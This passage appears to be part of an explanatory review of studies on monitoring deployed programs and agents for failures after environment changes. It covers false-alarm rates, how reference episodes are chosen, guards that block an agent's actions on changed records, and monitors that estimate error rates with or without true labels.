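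Each alarm from a server program started a repair session that took Codex 42 minutes on average. Cao and colleagues used recorded episodes to simulate ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Even when the program kept working, the general monitor started a repair session in 68% of deployments.

These sessions raised the programs' output from 93% to 96% of what it would have been without the change. But if a session cost as much as a day's work, the calls would cause a net loss of four percentage points.

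Reacting to every change brought little benefit when programs did fail. In Seaquest and the server task, the general monitor preserved no more of the original output than a rule that raised an alarm when a day's success fell below half that of the preceding days, which preserved 82%.

### Why unchanged episodes hide the problem

Before testing the general monitor, Cao and colleagues set limits of 10% on missed failures and 5% on unchanged episodes flagged. They revised the monitor after early versions missed too many Seaquest failures. The final version met both limits in four further rounds of changes to the game. Neither limit covered programs that kept working after a change.

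On a test with only failures and unchanged episodes, the monitor would have detected 97% of failures with a false alarm rate of 3%. But every failure in that test would come from a changed game and every success from an unchanged one, so a monitor could get a perfect result just by detecting the change. FIDeL's test on robot video avoided this problem by including harmless anomalies and labelling them separately from failures.

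Tests of factory inspection systems can miss the same weakness. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) studied detectors that look for missing or extra parts by comparing photographs with images of good products. On ordinary test images, two of the best detectors had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.964. When the researchers randomly darkened some images and zoomed out on others, these fell to 0.681 and 0.623. Many good products then received higher anomaly scores than a typical faulty product had in the original images.

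In the same study, a classifier trained on good images and on copies edited to contain faults had an AUROC of 0.932 on ordinary images and 0.925 on the altered set, although its training included no changes in brightness or zoom. The examples of faults may have helped it ignore harmless differences, but it also used a different network and scoring method, which could also explain the result.

A record can change after a software agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared guards that can block such an action. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, a guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked every action, and one that reacted to a new version of the record blocked 80%. A guard that checked written conditions for a safe action blocked none. It also prevented every unsafe action that its conditions covered,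 but let through all five additional hazards that they left out.

### Alike or varied reference episodes

With fewer reference episodes, the general monitor's ranges are narrower, so normal behaviour is more likely to fall outside them. In Seaquest, it flagged 9% of unchanged episodes when given five reference episodes, 6% with ten and 3% with 20. It missed 9%, 2% and 3% of failures, respectively.

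The variety of the reference episodes mattered as well as their number. Cao and colleagues compared ten episodes chosen to be alike with ten chosen to cover the range of normal outcomes.

| Ten reference episodes | Seaquest: unchanged episodes flagged | Servers: unchanged episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | 10% | 18% |
| Varied | 6% | 1% |

The varied references missed only slightly more failures, by 0.7 percentage points in Seaquest and 2.1 in the server task, so including poor episodes did little to hide failures here. These episodes came from the unchanged environment, and a program that performs poorly there may look quite different from one whose controls no longer work. The result might not hold if the reference contained the same kinds of failure that the monitor later had to detect.

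Varied reference episodes from the unchanged environment may also do little to prevent alarms after harmless changes. No selection of ordinary Seaquest episodes includes a game without sharks, for example. The comparison covered only unchanged episodes, so it did not test whether variety helps after a change.

In Craftax, even 20 episodes were far too few. The general monitor caught every failure, but it also flagged 68% of unchanged days and every changed program that still worked. Cao and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (*Craftax*, 2024) designed the game so that players keep meeting new situations as they explore.

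The length of the test probably contributed too. Each day lasted 6,000 steps, and an alarm at any step was enough to flag it. An earlier test used shorter episodes, typically 211 to 250 steps, and the monitor flagged only 4% of the unchanged ones. However, those episodes were shorter than the monitor's 500-step window, and it missed 27% of the failures. On the long days, the outcome rule missed two of eight failures, flagged 7% of working programs and raised no alarms on unchanged days.

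### When success cannot be observed

An AppWorld program cannot check whether its report is correct, so the outcome rule has nothing to count. The general monitor can use only its structural statistics here, and it missed 61% of the failures. Many of the changes affected details it does not record. For example, one change swapped the sender and receiver in a list of payments, and another put the day before the month in dates.

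Over all eight programs in the first AppWorld study, the monitor flagged 36% of failing cases and 37% of working ones, so its alarms gave no useful information about failure. Cao and colleagues had changed their definition of failure for this task because earlier definitions produced too few failures, so they repeated the test on 16 new programs with the new definition fixed in advance. The monitor flagged 38% of failing cases and 40% of working ones.

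In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor for models that classify rows in a table. It looks for harmful changes without seeing outcomes. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on familiar, labelled examples. These aims conflict when the new batch resembles the familiar data. If they conflict much less than usual, the monitor raises an alarm. In tests on 14 datasets, it was much less prone to false alarms after harmless changes than existing methods. This result may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose some of the monitor's settings using data they knew had changed.

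If someone can check a few outcomes, a monitor can estimate the error rate directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with many labels predicted by another model. Suppose that model judges 10% of 1,000 reports to be wrong. A person checks 50 other reports and finds seven errors (14%), while the model finds four (8%). The model's estimate was six points too low on the checked reports, so the corrected error rate for the larger set is

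10% + (14% − 8%) = 16%

The monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. This limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment, no matter how inaccurate the predicted labels are. A change that does not raise the error rate is therefore unlikely to trigger an alarm.

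Averaging can delay alarms. If a program makes no errors for 90 days and then gets every report wrong, its average error rate takes another ten days to reach 10%.
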